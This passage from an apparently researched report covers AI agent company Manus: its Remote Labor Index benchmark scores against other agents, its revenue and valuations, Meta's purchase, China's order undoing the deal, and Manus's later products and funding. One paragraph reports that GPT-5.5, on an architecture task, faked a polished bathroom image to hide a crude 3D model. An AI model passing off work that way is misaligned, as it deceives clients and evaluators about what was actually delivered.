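| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 | $210 |

All six agents failed almost all of the 240 projects. Manus came first with six successes, compared with five each for Grok 4 and Claude and three for ChatGPT agent (counts calculated from the percentages). Differences that small could easily disappear in another set of 240 projects.

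The Elo scores are more informative because they also reflect partial progress on failed projects. Evaluators compared two agents' attempts at the same project and chose the one closer to completion, or the better one if both had succeeded. A 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, and the human professionals' score is fixed at 1,000. Manus's 55-point lead over ChatGPT agent gives it about a 58% chance of winning a comparison between them. That advantage is modest, but it is based on far more evidence than nine successful projects. ChatGPT agent also moves up from fifth place to third on this measure.

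Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but only 56.9% of the time on which of two attempts was better. They picked opposite winners in 5.9% of comparisons, so most of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie.

For the bare models, the researchers used either Scale's computer-use scaffold or OpenHands, an open-source one. The choice affected the results, as GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it worked through a screen. Manus is a finished product whose scaffold reflects years of its makers' experience, so its narrow win over Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to the view that an application company can add something to a model. The result does not show how much Manus's makers added, because Mazeika and colleagues do not identify the models it was using.

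The failures were often basic. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. The failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and collecting data from the web. The last two are close to the research and documents the Manus team had chosen to focus on, but they make up a small part of the index, so a customer who wanted a market report could reasonably expect better than a 2.5% success rate.

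The researchers did not test Genspark, Operator or Deep Research, so the index does not show how Manus compares with them. It does support Manus's claim to have been ahead of ChatGPT agent in late 2025, though only by a little.

### How the index changed by July 2026

Manus improved slowly on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* while the best models improved quickly. On the leaderboard, Manus 1.0 and 1.5 both score 2.50%, and Manus 1.6 Max scores 2.92%, a difference of one project. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in Cowork, Anthropic's agent product. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.33% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Claude Fable 5's score equals about 38 projects, compared with seven for Manus 1.6 Max.

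Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the increase came not only from better models but also from a much better set-up for the three newest ones. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, each company's own coding agent, with an added tool for operating a screen. They had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when a job needed one. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

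Differences in money, time and tools therefore explain some of the gap between Manus and Fable 5, but probably not all of it. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the same $50 budget, so the choice of model mattered even in the new conditions. A fairer test would give Manus a current model and the same resources, but the leaderboard has no such entry.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had tuned on earlier agents, including Manus 1.6 Max. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a 17.9% automation rate, when humans had given it 6.25%. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was crude and misshapen.

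## How did the competition bear on the sale to Meta?

Competition probably influenced the sale, though the evidence is clearer for Meta than for Manus. Meta had no agent to match OpenAI's or Google's. Manus was growing fast when Meta agreed to buy it, and Xiao did not mention rivals when he announced the sale.

### Manus and Genspark before the sale

ByteDance offered $30 million for Butterfly Effect in early 2024, when Monica was growing quickly, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited in *Meta Acquires Manus in Multibillion-Dollar Deal* (Sun, 2025). Xiao did not sell, possibly because the offer was below the $50 million valuation at which the venture capital firm ZhenFund had invested the previous August.

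Investors including Tencent valued the company at $85 million in November 2024. The American venture capital firm Benchmark then led a $75 million round at a valuation of nearly $500 million. Press reports date that round to April 2025, but Manus later wrote that it had raised the money before its March launch. If so, Benchmark agreed to almost six times the November valuation before the public had seen the product.

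The US Treasury later reviewed Benchmark's investment under its restrictions on funding Chinese AI. The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025) reports that the founders moved to Singapore in May 2025 and that the company had closed its China team by July. They also turned down money from Chinese local governments and shelved a Chinese version they had planned with Alibaba. These moves made Manus easier for an American company to buy, whether or not the founders intended that.

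On 17 December 2025 Manus announced annual recurring revenue above $100 million. Its total revenue run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $125 million. The company said it had grown by more than 20% a month since releasing Manus 1.5 in mid-October, which implies a run rate of at most about $87 million then. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* estimated $90 million for August. If both figures are right, revenue hardly grew in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, then grew quickly after the new version of Manus came out. But the August figure is only an estimate, and something other than competition from OpenAI could explain such a pause.

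Genspark started 2025 at about the same valuation as Manus. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Startup Genspark Valued at $1.25bn in Oversubscribed Series B* (2025) describes Genspark's two funding rounds that year, and Sacra's *Genspark* estimates the company's revenue.

| | Manus | Genspark |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in early 2025 | nearly $500 million | about $530 million |
| Annualised revenue in mid-2025 (estimates) | $90 million (August) | $36 million (May) |
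| Valuation in late 2025 | $2 billion (sought from investors) | $1.25 billion |
| Annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | over $125 million | $85 million (estimate) |

At $2 billion, Manus was worth about 16 times its revenue run rate. Genspark's valuation was about 15 times the year-end estimate, or 25 times the $50 million run rate that Genspark (2025) announced with the funding. Manus was ahead of Genspark, its closest start-up rival, and investors were willing to give it a higher valuation as a result.

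### The deal

Meta and Manus announced the sale on 29 December without disclosing the price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal then reported $2.5 billion, plus $500 million to retain staff.

Manus was seeking new funding at a $2 billion valuation when Meta approached, according to a Wall Street Journal report that M.G. Siegler (2025) quotes in *Manus: The Hands of AI Fate*. The Journal dated the talks to mid-December. The automatic summary of Caixin Global's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025) dates the first contact to October or November, so an informal approach may have come first. Liu Yuan of ZhenFund told LatePost that the negotiations took just over ten days, so fast that "we even wondered if it was a fake offer".

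Xiao was to become a vice president at Meta, reporting to its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan. Manus would keep selling subscriptions and operating from Singapore, while Meta built Manus's agents into Meta AI and other products. A Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

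### Why Manus sold and why Meta bought

Xiao said that joining Meta gave Manus "a stronger, more sustainable foundation" without changing how it worked or made decisions. On X he wrote that the team could now build "at a scale we never could have imagined". Manus called the sale validation of its work and said it hoped to reach the millions of businesses and billions of people on Meta's platforms. Meta said it would "scale this service to many more businesses". In these statements, neither Xiao nor the two companies gave competition as a motive.

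Manus may still have sold because competition from the model companies was growing. OpenAI had a similar product, and two of Manus's suppliers had their own agents. But Manus was growing by 20% a month and could apparently have raised money at a $2 billion valuation, so it did not need rescuing. Anna Fang of ZhenFund, an investor in Manus, came closest to discussing the threat. In Caixin Global's summary, she said that Manus had found a niche despite larger competitors and had grown by 20% to 30% a month since October. She described competition as something Manus had survived, but an investor who had just profited from the sale would be likely to describe it that way.

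Founders of a fast-growing company can still fear rivals. Zhang had estimated the company's lead at only three months, and founders who believe that have good reason to sell while revenue is rising. No public statement by Xiao or his investors shows that they reasoned this way.

There is better evidence that Manus wanted Meta's reach and capital. The Wall Street Journal reported that expanding worldwide without such a partner would have been logistically and financially difficult. Agents were also expensive to run. *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*, an October 2026 analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, cites a report by The Information that Manus paid Anthropic about $2 for an average task. The spending Ji described, at $340,000 a day, would have used up the company's entire run rate. Competition is indirectly relevant here, because Google and OpenAI could run agents on their own models and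 offer them to far more users.

Later events partly support this explanation. Within two months of the purchase, Meta had begun adding Manus to Ads Manager, its tool for advertisers, and made it available to more than 10 million of them. By the end of June 2026, Manus's annualised revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million. This growth was not necessarily due to Meta, because demand for agents was clearly rising anyway. Genspark grew from an estimated $85 million to $250 million between the end of 2025 and March 2026 without Meta's help.

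Journalists mostly inferred that Meta was trying to catch up. The Decoder noted that Meta had little to show in agents and that its Llama models had lost ground. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech* called the purchase a rapid response to consumer agents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Caixin Global's summary listed Google and OpenAI among the possible buyers but added that their priorities differed from Manus's.

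The most convincing evidence came after the deal collapsed, when Meta stepped up work on its own agent. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* that this work led to an app called Muse. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, a week after Manus became independent again.

Siegler argued that Meta was also buying a business. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold AI to customers, while Meta mainly used it to improve its advertising and had trouble justifying its spending to investors. Manus already had paying subscribers. Buying a business would also explain why Xiao was to report to Olivan rather than to Meta's head of AI.

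Manus therefore seems most likely to have sold for reach and money, and Meta to have bought it because Meta lacked an agent business. Pressure from the model companies may well have made the offer more attractive. But the sale does not confirm the warning that big labs would steamroll Manus, since a company being steamrolled would not usually be growing by 20% a month.

### Alexandr Wang's two roles

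Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, had been Meta's chief AI officer since June 2025, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. He was also a senior author on the Remote Labor Index, on which Manus narrowly came first in October 2025, so he presumably knew the results before the public did.

Wang does not seem to have used the index to justify the purchase. In the part of his announcement that Sun quotes, he called the Manus team "world class at exploring the capability overhang of today's models" and did not mention any benchmark. (A capability overhang is ability that models already have but products do not yet use.) Manus did not mention the index in its announcement either, and cited the number of tokens processed and virtual computers created.

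The index may still have drawn Wang's attention to Manus, especially if Meta first made contact in October or November. But Manus also released version 1.5 and began growing faster in October, which would have interested a buyer at least as much as a narrow benchmark win. There is no sign that Wang's position affected the scores, although his double role is one more reason to want other tests.

### China blocks the sale

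China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On 27 April, the office that reviews the security of foreign investments prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported that the office's parent body, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the country's main planning agency, announced the decision.

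China's announcement blocking the acquisition was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Caixin Global later described the grounds as national security, which fits the role of the office that issued the announcement. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. Manus's move to Singapore had eased American concerns about the company, but China could still block the sale.

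Meta cut Manus off from its internal data at the start of June. It told employees to move their projects elsewhere because it was "sunsetting" the product, according to a memo described in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Three earlier investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, then bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion, a person close to Manus told 财新网 (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again under its founders and called itself an "independent agent lab".

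### Manus against its rivals since September 2026

Manus 2.0 followed on 28 September with a new scaffold called Cascade, which loads specialised abilities only when a job needs them. In one tested configuration, Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens, finished 28.2% sooner and cost 32% less to run than the old system, according to the company's posts in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026). Those savings are useful, but a single configuration is weak evidence of the savings on an average job.

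The new version can also start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and users can buy a cloud computer that keeps running between tasks. A separate app, Cue, gives each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer, and lets several agents divide a job in a group chat.

Meta's Muse also does much of this. It plans tasks, uses a browser, sends emails and keeps working in the cloud after the user closes the app. 钛媒体 reports an outside estimate that people downloaded it more than 3.4 million times in under three weeks. Meta can also put it in WhatsApp and smart glasses. But Amazon blocked Muse from its website on 21 September as an unauthorised agent, so having billions of users does not guarantee Meta access to other companies' services. OpenAI released dots, a personal agent with its own cloud computer, the day after Manus 2.0 came out.

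Manus Flex, launched on 29 September, lets users connect an API key from their existing account with a model provider. The provider bills them directly for the model, and Manus charges only for the other services a task uses. The first partners, OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, offer many models between them. Flex applies Ji's idea of keeping the model replaceable. When customers use it, Manus no longer has to pay for the model, an agent's largest variable cost. Customers can also see what they are paying Manus for apart from the model.

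A plan for businesses followed on 13 October, starting at $20 per person per month. On the same day, Manus announced a partnership with the Chinese phone maker OPPO to bring agents to smartphones. OPPO could replace some of the reach Manus lost with Meta, although nothing suggests it can match the reach of Meta's apps.

Xiao also wrote in September that the company was preparing a version for China, according to *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (雷达财经, 2026). It would presumably run on Chinese models, since Anthropic and Google do not allow theirs to be used there. It would also compete with WorkBuddy, a similar agent from Tencent that had 6.6 million monthly users in July. Tencent took over Benchmark's shares that month and became Manus's largest outside investor, so Manus may soon compete with a shareholder as well as its suppliers.

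On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. Bloomberg had reported a target valuation of about $4 billion, twice what the investors had paid Meta. The target was 8 to 10 times annualised revenue, a lower multiple than in December 2025. Genspark's multiple is similar. It extended its last funding round at a $2.6 billion valuation (Chowdhry, *Genspark Raises $100 Million Series B Extension At $2.6 Billion Valuation*), about ten times its estimated revenue in March.

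Manus will not begin the process of listing its shares in Hong Kong before 2027, according to a source quoted in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The latest revenue figure, a run rate of about $500 million, dates from June, before the separation was complete. It is not known how much of that business came through Meta or how much has stayed.
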